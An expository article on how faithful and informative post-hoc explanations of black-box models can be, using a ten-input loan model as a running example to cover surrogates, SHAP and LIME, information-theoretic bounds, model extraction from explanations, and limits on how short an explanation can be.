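# Fidelity and information limits of post-hoc explanations of black-box models

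## Black-box models, their explanations and what fidelity means

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gives the outputs it gives, produced after training and without changing the model. These models are mostly black boxes, meaning that anyone with access can feed in an input and see the output, but the inner workings are either secret, as with a bank's scoring system, or too complicated to follow, as with a neural network of millions of learned numbers. The procedure that produces the explanation, which may itself be a model, is called the explainer.

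Lawmakers have begun to ask for such explanations. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, point to Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, and argue that a developer cannot make an explanation up, because it has to be based on the model and the case at hand. This link is usually called fidelity, and an explanation has high fidelity if it closely matches the behaviour of the model it explains. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced the explainer LIME, conceded that often only a complete description of the model could be completely faithful to it. Most explanations therefore leave something out, and what they leave out matters a good deal.

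### A loan model with 1,024 answers

Suppose a bank's model takes ten yes/no facts about an applicant: income above £30,000, clean payment record, savings, guarantor, home ownership, two years in the present job, other debts, an account at the bank, a request above £10,000, and an online application. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so a table of 1,024 rows, each ending in "approve" or "refuse", describes the model's behaviour completely. Suppose also that the answers follow a short rule that no applicant knows. The model approves anyone with a high income and a clean record, and anyone with savings and a guarantor, and it refuses everybody else. That makes 448 approvals and 576 refusals, and six of the ten inputs make no difference. Few real models can be written out in full like this, since even sixty yes/no inputs would require a table of more than 10¹⁸ rows.

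Maria has a clean record and savings, but a low income and no guarantor. The model refuses her.

One way to explain a black box is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to its outputs. A global surrogate is meant to hold over all inputs. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes an early example, TREPAN, which grows a decision tree by querying a neural network. When the tree needs more cases, TREPAN generates them and has the network label them. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each split, and in the paper's experiments it stopped at 15 splits so that a person could still read the tree. For the loan model, a tree with two splits, which approves only applicants with a high income and a clean record, agrees with the model on 832 of the 1,024 rows, or 81%. It rejects every applicant whom the model approves only because of savings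 and a guarantor. A tree with six splits would match the model on every row.

A local surrogate is fitted to match the model closely near one row, even if it matches poorly on most of the table. Among Maria's row and the ten rows that differ from it in a single answer, the model approves only two, the one with a higher income and the one with a guarantor. The rule "approve if income is high or there is a guarantor" therefore matches the model on all eleven rows. It also matches on 54 of the 56 rows within two changes of Maria's, but on only 704 rows (69%) in the whole table. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) use "coverage" for the size of the region a surrogate is meant for. They describe a three-way trade-off in which reducing coverage allows higher fidelity at the same complexity, or the same fidelity with a simpler surrogate.

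An attribution is a list of scores for how much each input contributed to one output. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average output over the table is 0.44 and Maria's is 0. A common method, explained in the next part, divides that difference among the inputs. It assigns −0.32 to her low income, −0.32 to the missing guarantor, +0.10 each to her clean record and her savings, and 0 to the rest.

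Maria might care more about what to do next. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving refused applicants a counterfactual explanation, which tells them what would have had to be different for them to get the answer they wanted, ideally the smallest such change. In their example, a person refused a loan on £30,000 a year would have got it on £45,000. Two equally small changes would have reversed Maria's refusal, a higher income or a guarantor. Both explanations are true of the model, but neither shows that the higher income wouldn't help her if she then missed a payment.

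The last kind is a rule that holds near one case. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) look for a few conditions that almost guarantee the model's answer, whatever the other inputs are. A rule's precision is the share of cases meeting its conditions that get the same answer (they required at least 95%), and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions. On a lending data set, they found that a credit score of 649 or below was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For Maria, the rule "low income and no guarantor: refuse" has a precision of 100% and covers 256 rows, a quarter of the table. The rule makes no prediction for the other three quarters, but its conditions make clear where it stops applying.

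### How LIME and KernelSHAP work

LIME and KernelSHAP, two widely used explainers, arrive at their scores by nearly the same route:

1. Draw a random string of ones and zeros, one digit per feature. A one leaves that feature as it is in the case to be explained, and a zero switches it off.
2. Run the black-box model on the altered case and record the output.
3. Repeat many times, and give each altered case a weight.
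4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the ones and zeros, counting the heavily weighted cases more, and read off its coefficients as the attribution.

The fitted model is g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M, where z is the string of digits, M is the number of features and φᵢ is the score of feature i. The number of runs in step 2 is the query budget. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a model of 1,000 decision trees 5,000 times on a laptop in under three seconds, but needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image classifier.

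LIME and KernelSHAP differ mainly in how they weight the altered cases. LIME weights each case by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ a width that the user picks. It also caps the number of non-zero coefficients to keep the list short. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced KernelSHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that such choices are rules of thumb. They gave a string with k ones the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of strings with k ones. With ten features (M = 10), a string with one feature on or one feature off gets 70 times the weight of a string with five on. According to *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025), the idea is that a feature in isolation gives the explainer more information.

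With these weights the regression returns Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each feature's score is the average change in the expected output when that feature is switched on, taken over every possible order of switching on the features. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scores satisfy three conditions together: the scores and φ₀ add up to the model's output for the case, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it at least as much. Maria's scores meet the first condition: 0.44 − 0.32 − 0.32 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0. The condition guarantees a match only for her full row. With just her clean record and savings switched on, and the other answers filled in evenly, the model approves 75% of the time, while the scores and φ₀ add up to 0.64.

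*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one case of a general recipe, in which the user picks a family of simple models, a way of perturbing the input and a measure of error. The way of perturbing the input deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. LIME deletes words from text and greys out patches of images. KernelSHAP replaces missing features with values from other cases in the data, usually treating the features as independent. Its scores therefore depend on the data as well as on the model. If one applicant in ten had a guarantor instead of one in two, the starting value φ₀ would drop from 0.44 to 0.29 and the scores would change too, even though the model's 1,024 answers stayed the same.

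### Fidelity, accuracy, stability and ease of understanding

People call an explanation "good" for at least four different reasons. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, discussed a checklist that separated fidelity (agreement with the network), accuracy (agreement with the truth), consistency (rules from different training sessions classify alike) and comprehensibility (few rules with few conditions each). Stability is a more common requirement in later work, meaning that a slight change in the input should not change the explanation much.

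Fidelity measures how well a surrogate matches the black-box model, while accuracy measures how well it matches the truth. Páez stresses in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that a surrogate is a model of another model, whereas a scientific model is usually a model of something in the world. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant who would have repaid. A surrogate that also refuses him is more faithful but less accurate than one that approves him. Zhou concluded that anyone who wants to know how a network works should ignore accuracy altogether, since a surrogate that corrects the network's mistakes misdescribes the network. Craven and Shavlik's trees did correct some of their network's mistakes on a data set of DNA sequences, where they agreed with the network on 85.7% of test cases and with the truth on 87.6%.

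A surrogate can also have high fidelity but predict actual outcomes much less accurately than its model does, so fidelity alone does not show how accurate a surrogate is. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variance in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model fitted directly to the costs. Part of the surrogate's shortfall is probably peculiar to this network, because a network that had correctly learned the linear trend in the costs would have passed it on to its surrogate. By contrast, Craven and Shavlik found that trees extracted from networks were more accurate than trees grown from the data alone on all four of their data sets, although the difference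 was not statistically significant on the DNA sequences just mentioned. TREPAN had the advantage of being able to use as many extra labelled cases as it needed.

An explanation can be unstable even when its fidelity is perfect. If one of Maria's answers changes so that she now has a missed payment, the model still refuses her, but the exact score for her low income shrinks from −0.32 to −0.10, and a higher income would no longer get her the loan. The explanation changes because the model behaves differently for the two sets of answers. Instability can also come from the explainer. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation has its own sources of uncertainty, and Poyiadzi and colleagues found that a coefficient in a local surrogate changed sign as they widened the neighbourhood around a single unchanged case.

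Günther and colleagues point out that an explanation can be correct and stable but still trivial. For example, "The model looked at your ten answers" is true of every applicant, so no applicant learns anything from it.

Ease of understanding is also separate from fidelity. The full table of 1,024 rows has perfect fidelity, but hardly anyone would read it. A short explanation can be easy to read and still mispredict the model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) used short LIME explanations of positive decisions on three credit data sets as rules for predicting the model, and the false positive rates were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. This is a harsh test, because LIME explanations are not meant as rules, but a customer may well read a short list of reasons as one. Examining the explanation more closely does not help much. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying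 VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, note that how plausible an explanation seems to people need not match how faithful it is. Someone who sees an odd explanation cannot tell from it whether the explainer has failed or the model really is odd.

Fidelity can mean matching a model's outputs or matching the reasons behind them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines the use of open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, reports that agreement in predictions does not imply agreement in attributions. The direction of the scale also varies. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as an error, so lower is better.

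### Counting information in bits

The new information an explanation gives someone can be measured in bits. The entropy of an uncertain outcome, in bits, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible result and the sum is over all results. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits because its result is less surprising on average.

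If one row of the loan table is drawn at random and the model's answer is hidden, someone who knows only that 448 of the 1,024 rows are approvals faces 0.99 bits of uncertainty, almost as much as for a fair coin toss. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y | X) is the entropy of Y that remains once X is known. Learning whether the applicant has a high income reduces the uncertainty to 0.88 bits, so the mutual information between income and the answer is 0.11 bits. Learning the two-question tree's prediction instead reduces it to 0.61 bits, a gain of 0.38 bits. A surrogate that refused every applicant would agree with the model on 56% of rows while providing no information about its answers, which is why the tree's 81% agreement sounds much better than 0.38 bits out of 0.99.

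The count depends on what the person knew beforehand. For someone who has no idea how the bank decides and treats each row as a separate coin toss, the table holds 1,024 bits, and each query to the model reveals one of them. Mutual information also assumes that the observer can work out every consequence of what they learn, however long it takes, which is unrealistic for people and most computers.

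Proofs can establish limits that apply to any explainer. They can show whether an explanation, or a meta-explanation built by combining, selecting or retelling other explanations, can contain any information about the model that the model itself does not. They can also show how short a faithful explanation can be, how much a single local explanation rules out, and how many queries an explainer needs. Experiments are needed to test whether the usual measures of fidelity identify the faithful explanations, and whether explanations help people and machines predict a model better. Studies over time are needed to find out how long an explanation stays true once the bank retrains its model, and what it takes to keep it true.

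## Whether an explanation can contain more than the model: the theory

An explanation cannot contain more information about a model than the model does, and neither can an explanation of an explanation. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which processing data never increases their mutual information with anything else. However, most explanations that people use break at least one of the theorem's assumptions.

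### The data processing inequality

Call the model f, the explanation E and the meta-explanation M. Suppose an explainer computes E from f, and somebody then computes M from E without going back to f. Then

I(f; M) ≤ I(f; E) ≤ H(f),

where H(f) is the uncertainty about the model for someone who hasn't seen it yet. To prove the first step, count the information that E and M together give about f in two different orders. It equals I(f; E) + I(f; M | E), and it also equals I(f; M) + I(f; E | M). Anyone who already has E learns nothing more about f from M, so I(f; M | E) is zero. That leaves I(f; E) = I(f; M) + I(f; E | M), and the last term can't be negative. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the inequality for random as well as deterministic processing, so it also applies to explainers like LIME that draw random samples.

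For the loan model, H(f) is 1,024 bits if the reader treats the answer for each of the 1,024 rows as an independent, fair coin toss. If the explainer tells Maria that the model refused her and lists every change to a single feature that would have reversed the refusal, she learns the model's answers for her row and its ten neighbours, which is 11 bits. If a clerk then passes on only the refusal and whether a higher income would have reversed it, the clerk's message contains 2 of those bits, and rewording it cannot recover the other nine.

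A meta-explanation that combines several explanations can contain more information than any one of them. If the clerk joins Maria's list to the list of an applicant who differs from her in at least three answers, the two lists cover different rows and the combined list contains 22 bits. A meta-explanation can contain at most the information in all the explanations it combines, taken together.

The inequality needs the following conditions:

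- The explainer uses only the model and random numbers that have nothing to do with it.
- Whoever makes M uses only E and unrelated random numbers, and does not run the model again.
- The reader has unlimited computing power.
- The reader knows how the explainer works and has a probability for each model that f might be. The bits are averages over those models, so a single lucky explanation may narrow things down further than the average.

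This argument doesn't require the explanation to be faithful. An explainer that swapped "approve" and "refuse" on every row would have a fidelity of zero, but a reader who knew about the swap would still get all 1,024 bits. The inequality limits how much information an explanation can contain, but it can't be used to tell whether the explanation would mislead a reader.

Explanations can still seem to add information for one of four reasons: the reader has seen only some of the model's outputs, the reader has limited computing power, the explainer has used facts from outside the model, or someone has averaged several explanations to reduce their noise.

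### Readers who have seen only some of the outputs

Maria has seen one output, while her explainer may have run the model thousands of times. The information she gains from the explanation, I(f; E | the outputs she has seen), can therefore be large, but it is zero for someone who already has the full table.

A reader may be able to deduce some of a model's outputs from the ones they have already seen. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works for linear classifiers, which approve an applicant when a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold. If such a model refuses two applicants, it also refuses everyone on the straight line between them. If it approves Ann and refuses Ben, it also refuses everyone beyond Ben on the straight line from Ann through Ben. A reader can check whether the answers they have imply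 a particular new one by solving a linear optimisation problem, which is fast on a computer. An explanation that gave only implied answers would add no bits for that reader.

Counterfactual explanations reveal far more about a model than yes/no answers do. Otto and colleagues prove that one counterfactual is enough to recover a linear classifier exactly if the explainer measures closeness with a differentiable distance, such as straight-line distance. With straight-line distance, the nearest point with a different answer lies on the model's boundary, and the line from the applicant to that point meets the boundary at a right angle, which fixes the boundary's position. With a non-differentiable distance, such as the sum of the changes in each feature, p + 1 counterfactuals are enough for a model with p features. The proofs assume that the explainer returns the exact nearest point and that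 features can take any value, so they don't apply to a table of yes/no answers like the loan model's.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied gradients, a form of attribution that gives the rate at which the output changes with each input feature. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so one gradient is enough to copy it. They also proved that gradients are enough to copy a neural network with one layer of h hidden units, where each unit outputs zero until a weighted sum of the inputs becomes positive and then rises in a straight line. Such a network divides the input space into cells, and the gradient is constant within each cell. Their algorithm searches along a random line for a place where the gradient jumps. The jump gives the weights of one hidden unit, except for their sign. After h searches have found all the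 units, the algorithm finds the signs by solving 2h linear equations.

If no unit's weights are a combination of the others', the algorithm recovers the network exactly, with high probability, from roughly h log h queries, regardless of the number of input features, d. With outputs alone, the number of queries has to grow with d × h. This saving is about what one would expect, since a gradient is a list of d numbers and an output is a single number. Anyone who can run the model could also estimate the same gradient from about d outputs by changing one feature at a time.

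In their experiments, Milli and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers, with and without gradients:

| Model to be copied | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 (in theory) |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network, colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries only tenfold, and they barely helped when a ResNet-18 was trained to copy a VGG11. Smoothing the gradients, which people do to make the pictures clearer, made almost no difference. The experiments measured the copies' accuracy on the true labels, not their agreement with the original model. Two networks with equal accuracy can disagree on many individual images, so only the theorem establishes exact recovery.

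Later, *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presented the first attack that exactly reproduces the behaviour of decision trees and tree ensembles, using optimal counterfactuals. Attacks that use common explainers have had less consistent results. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, lists one that needed 100 queries to copy a logistic regression on breast cancer data from labels and LIME or SHAP scores, but pixel-level explanations of images were ineffective. *Cutpurse* (2026) describes how an attack of this type, called Autolycus, works. The attacker alters sample cases along the features with the highest scores and has the model label the results. The scores mainly help the attacker choose useful queries, and much of the information comes from the model's labels.

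### Readers with limited computing power

A reader who has the whole model may still learn from an explanation, because mutual information assumes unlimited computing power, which no reader has. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code. The coded message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text does, but it is nearly useless to anyone who can't break the code.

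They therefore define usable information relative to a family V of predictors, meaning the ones that a particular observer is able to use. Each predictor q gives probabilities for an outcome Y after seeing X:

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ q(Y | X) that predictors in V can reach or approach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that don't see X. V must include predictors that ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in a network's predictions, so that figure measures usable information for an observer limited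 to linear predictors.

The standard example uses two fair coin tosses, A and B, recorded as 0 or 1. Let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A and B determine Y, so their mutual information with Y is 1 bit. Now let V be the family of logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The sums for (0,0) and (1,1) always add up to the same total as the sums for (0,1) and (1,0), so a logistic regression can't score one pair low and the other pair high. Its best prediction is 50% every time. This leaves the uncertainty about Y at 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Adding the exclusive-or as a third input raises the usable information to 1 bit, because the regression can put all its weight on that input. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because the third input was computed from the first two.

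The loan model behaves similarly. Given the ten answers, the best logistic regression can in effect only count how many of the four relevant facts are in the applicant's favour. It predicts correctly for everyone with fewer or more than two. With exactly two, a third of the applicants get the loan, and the regression can't separate them from the rest, which leaves 0.34 bits of uncertainty. Supplying the two combinations that make up the bank's rule ("high income and clean record", "savings and guarantor") removes all of it.

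| What the predictor sees | Mutual information with the answer | Usable by a logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Two random bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The two bits and their exclusive-or | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Ten facts about a loan applicant | 0.99 bits | 0.64 bits |
| The ten facts and the two combinations | 0.99 bits | 0.99 bits |

The exclusive-or example makes explanations look somewhat more useful than they are, because the extra input is the answer itself. An explainer that only stated each output would do just as well. In a fairer test, the reader would see an explanation once and then predict the outputs for new cases. The loan rule would pass this test, since a reader who knows which facts to combine can do it for any applicant.

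The data processing inequality is a theorem about mutual information. Usable information is a different quantity that doesn't obey it, and Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation. In *Data Checklist*, which uses the same measure to look for flaws in data sets, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) deny that there is any violation, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. Their wording is better, because the theorem remains true.

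One can also estimate usable information in practice by training predictors. Zhang and colleagues train one copy of a language model with the input and another without it, and compare how well they predict. In a data set of tweets labelled for hate speech, the full tweets held 0.649 bits that a small language model could use, and the offensive words alone held 0.563. Someone could do the same with the words that an explanation highlights, training the predictors to predict the black-box model's outputs. The result would depend on the predictor chosen, and it isn't clear which predictors a human reader can use.

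*From Entropy to Epiplexity* takes the idea further by also counting the length of the predictor. Finzi and colleagues consider all programs P that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to some data X. They pick the program with the smallest total

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E stands for the average. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity", which is the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the observer.

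Computation can increase both quantities. Finzi and colleagues prove this for time-bounded entropy using pseudorandom generators, which stretch a random seed of k bits into n bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The Shannon entropy stays at k bits, but the time-bounded entropy for a fast observer grows by almost n − k bits. The new bits are noise to anyone without the seed, so this increase is hardly a gain in understanding.

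Their evidence for gains in structure comes mostly from experiments. They trained language models to predict what happens to a row of 64 black or white cells after 48 rounds of a simple updating rule. Rule 15 produced little apparent randomness or learnable structure, rule 30 produced much apparent randomness but no learnable structure, and rule 54 produced both. All three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. If explanations behave like this, an explainer could do a lot of computation without producing an informative explanation. That is an extrapolation, because Finzi and colleagues measured data sets, not explanations of models. They also warn that high epiplexity doesn't make the structure useful for a given task.

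How much a reader gains also depends on what they already have. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to market simulators and notes that the structural information in a simulator's output can collapse once the learner has its code. Similarly, a bank clerk who has the loan rule and can apply it gains little from a list of refusals. But when running the code takes too much computation, its output can still be informative. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone. Reading a description of its training algorithm doesn't give a reader what thousands of hours of running it would produce.

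### Explainers that bring in outside facts

If the explainer uses anything besides the model, the explanation can contain information that the model doesn't. Suppose the bank tells Maria that 90% of past applicants with her answers repaid their loans. If she had thought the chance of repayment was 50%, this removes 0.53 bits of her uncertainty about whether such an applicant repays. Somebody who already had the full table of the model's 1,024 answers would learn nothing about the model from this, but would learn as much as Maria about borrowers, because the table doesn't show who repaid.

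The separation is less clear for a reader who doesn't have the table. Training data are evidence about the model trained on them, so an explanation that includes some of the data may help the reader guess the model's other answers. Adding the data D can therefore raise I(f; E, D) above I(f; E), but never above H(f).

Many explainers mix the two sorts of information without marking which is which. KernelSHAP's scores, for example, depend on the data as well as the model. A counterfactual may also be an actual person's record, in which case the explanation discloses another customer's details. Otto and colleagues cite two studies of the privacy problems this causes. If the explainer uses only the model, the inequality also applies to the chain from data to model to explanation. The explanation then can't contain more about the training data than the model does, so any personal data in it must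 already have been in the model.

The explainer's own knowledge can enter the explanation by the same route. A language model that puts Maria's scores into words might add that people on low incomes default more often. That could be true of borrowers and still play no part in how the bank's model works. Maria would have learned something about lending, but she might well mistake it for a fact about the bank's model.

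### Averaging several noisy explanations

An explainer that samples gives slightly different scores each time. Its score for one feature is the correct score plus a bias b and a random error with variance σ². Averaging three scores with independent errors and the same bias reduces the variance to (σ² + σ² + σ²)/9 = σ²/3 but leaves the bias at (b + b + b)/3 = b. The expected squared error therefore falls from b² + σ² to b² + σ²/3.

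Maria's correct score for low income is −0.32. With a bias of 0.05 and random errors with a standard deviation σ of 0.06, one explainer is typically off by about 0.08. The average of three is off by about 0.06, and the average of a million would still be off by 0.05. Averaging also helps less if the random errors are positively correlated. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average of three is σ²(1 + 2r)/3. At r = 0.5, averaging removes only a third of the variance, instead of the two thirds it removes when the errors are uncorrelated.

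Shared bias is a realistic worry, because explainers often alter the inputs in similar ways. If income and guarantors are correlated among real applicants, three explainers that all treat them as independent may give nearly the same misleading score. The similarity of their scores would show only that the random errors are small.

Averaging the three lists does not conflict with the inequality, because the average contains no information that the lists lack. It also loses the extent to which they disagree. Producing the lists took three rounds of running the model, and a single explainer with three times the query budget would often have reduced its sampling error by about the same amount.

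### Selecting scores by a truthfulness test

*Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2022) combines several attributions for the same output by selecting among their scores instead of averaging them. To test the scores, the method raises and lowers each feature's value slightly and runs the model on both altered cases. A positive score passes if the output rises when the feature rises and falls when the feature falls. A negative score passes if the output moves in the opposite direction to the feature both times, and a score of zero passes if the output barely moves. The meta-explanation takes its scores from those that passed, starting with the feature whose alteration changes the output most, and gives a feature zero if none of its scores passed.

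They combined LIME, two explainers designed for neural networks (Integrated Gradients and LRP) and a baseline of random scores. On a credit card data set with 12 features, a typical result was:

| Explanation | Average number of features failing the test |
|---|---|
| LRP (best single explainer) | 4.26 |
| LIME | 6.49 |
| Random scores | 5.59 |
| Mean of all four | 4.25 |
| Selection by the test | 1.36 |

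Across all the data sets tested, selection reduced the number of failures by 63% compared with the original explanations and by 54% compared with taking the mean or median.

This meta-explanation does contain more than the explanations it combines. The method breaks the condition that M comes from E alone, because the test runs the model twice for every feature, or 24 times for a credit card applicant. The correct bound is the information in the original explanations and the 24 outputs together. The results support this reading. When Mollas and colleagues removed the random scores, the number of failures on the credit card data rose from 1.36 to 2.37. Random scores should contain no information about the model, so they probably helped by giving the test another score to choose from, which sometimes had the right sign by luck. An explainer with no other explanations to start from could have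 read most of the signs directly off the 24 outputs.

The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret, because Mollas and colleagues used the same test to select the scores and to judge the result, so any score that passed during selection would pass again. Testing whether selection makes explanations more faithful in general would require a different measure and a comparison with a single explainer given the same extra runs.

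Their results for averaging fit the analysis above. On data about aircraft engine wear, Integrated Gradients alone failed on 4.09 of 14 features, while the mean of all four explanations failed on 7.77. Leaving out LIME, which did worse than random scores on that data set, reduced the mean's failures to 6.65. Averaging can therefore be worse than using the best explainer alone, if one knows which that is.

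### Fitting a formula to a model

"Metamodel" usually means a surrogate model. *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2019) fits a mathematical formula to a black-box model. The method draws random inputs, runs the model on them and adjusts the formula to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the model's. It builds the formula from Meijer G-functions, a very general family that includes familiar functions, such as exponentials and logarithms, as special cases. Since the formula comes from running the model, it can't contain more information about the model than the model does.

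Alaa and van der Schaar then compute attributions from the formula itself, using its slopes to approximate it near one case. This second step does compute M from E alone. The attributions can't correct anything the formula got wrong about the model. Any gain from this step must be in usable information, which can increase because a few slopes are easier to read than a formula.

The user brings in outside information by choosing which formulas the method can use, and this choice can greatly affect the result. For one test function, a wavy curve known as a Bessel function, the method found a close match when it could use a wide class of expressions (R² = 0.999), but did worse than a flat line when restricted to polynomials (R² = −4.75). For a sine curve between 0 and 1, it returned formulas that contained no sine but had an R² of 0.999. They describe the curve well on that interval, but a reader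 who took them for the underlying law would make large errors beyond it.

Applying the method to medical data brings in information about the world. Alaa and van der Schaar trained a black-box model on records of 2,000 breast cancer patients and compared it with PREDICT, a risk calculator that doctors already use. The new model ranked patients by risk more accurately, scoring 0.833 against 0.762 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After fitting formulas to both models, they concluded that PREDICT overestimates the importance of some features. The formulas can show that the two models weigh the features differently, but judging which model is closer to the truth requires the patients' outcomes. The score of 0.833 was also measured on the black-box model, not on the formula that would replace it in the clinic.

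It is doubtful that people can use such formulas. According to NeurIPS's 2019 meta-review, the paper's reviewers questioned both the claim that the formulas are interpretable and the limited evaluation. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023), which proposes a different way of building the formulas, argues that training is very unlikely to find parameters that give an interpretable formula. An accurate formula in unfamiliar functions may give a doctor who can't read it no more usable information than the black box did.

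## How short an explanation can be and still match the model: the theory

The rule the loan model follows fits in one sentence and matches the model on all 1,024 rows. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people shouldn't expect this of explanations, because an explanation that matched the model on every input would be the model, and nobody would need the original. On this view, an explanation simpler than its model has to be wrong somewhere, and people who make high-stakes decisions should prefer models they can read directly.

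The argument does not distinguish what a model does from how it is written. A bank could implement the loan rule as 500 decision trees that vote. An exact explanation would behave just like the 500 trees, but it could be a tiny fraction of their size. Rudin's practical advice still holds, because a bank that found the short rule could discard the trees and use the rule.

### Exact surrogates

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods that search for such equivalents. The clearest case is the "born-again tree" of Vidal and Schiffer (2020), a single decision tree that gives the same output as a whole ensemble of trees on every input. The ensemble's splits divide the input space into boxes, and its output is constant within each box. The algorithm finds the smallest equivalent tree by solving small blocks of boxes first,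 reusing those results for larger blocks, and skipping any option it can prove is too big.

This search is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given ensemble is NP-hard, although it is easy to check two single trees against each other by going through their leaves.

The smallest tree may also be enormous. Suppose a model takes the majority vote of 21 one-question trees, each of which looks at a different yes/no input. A single tree that matches it has to keep testing inputs until eleven answers agree, and it needs a separate branch for every order in which that can happen, so the smallest one has 705,432 leaves. A decision diagram, which is a tree whose branches may rejoin, needs only 121 questions. "Approve if at least eleven of the 21 answers are yes" is shorter still. All three descriptions are exact, so how short an exact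 explanation can be depends on the language it is written in.

Other methods keep the model's form and remove parts of it. Emine and colleagues (2025), whose work Vidal and Ferry describe, drop trees from an ensemble and reweight the rest. Their program searches for an input on which the smaller ensemble disagrees with the original, requires the two to agree there, and repeats until no such input exists. For neural networks, Serra and colleagues (2020) identify units whose on/off state never changes, so that the network can be simplified without changing any prediction. Both methods match the original model exactly, but the smaller ensemble may still be far too big to read.

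### The shortest possible program

Kolmogorov complexity measures length in a way that depends much less on the language. The complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) points out that a program can always print the thing it describes, so the complexity can't be much greater than the length of that thing. For the loan model, a program could store the 1,024 answers and look them up, so K(f) is at most 1,024 bits plus a small fixed amount. Switching to another programming language changes K(f) by no more than the length of a translator between the two. The main drawback is that no procedure can compute K(f) for every f. Anyone who finds a program that computes f knows that K(f) is no greater than the program's length, but generally can't tell whether a shorter one exists.

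*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) builds a theory of explanations on this measure. An explanation is a function g that approximates the model f, and it counts as interpretable if K(g) is at most some threshold k, which represents how much a person can take in. This test is generous because a short program can pass it without being useful to a reader. For example, a short program that searches every possible continuation would play chess perfectly, but no computer could finish the search and nobody would learn chess from the code. Limits on K(g) are still useful, since an explanation that is too long for a reader under this measure is too long under any other.

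Two functions describe the trade-off between an explanation's length and its error. ε_f(k) is the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve, and κ_f(δ) is the smallest number of bits that brings the error down to δ. Each function determines the other, because ε_f(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ_f(δ). The error can be an average over the inputs the model receives or the largest error on any input, and several of the problems below come from confusing the two.

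Rao's central result, the complexity gap theorem, is that an explanation g must differ from the model f on at least one input if its complexity K(g) is lower than K(f) by more than a constant. If f and g agreed everywhere, the program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. This is Rudin's argument with the model replaced by the shortest program that behaves like it, and it is correct in this form.

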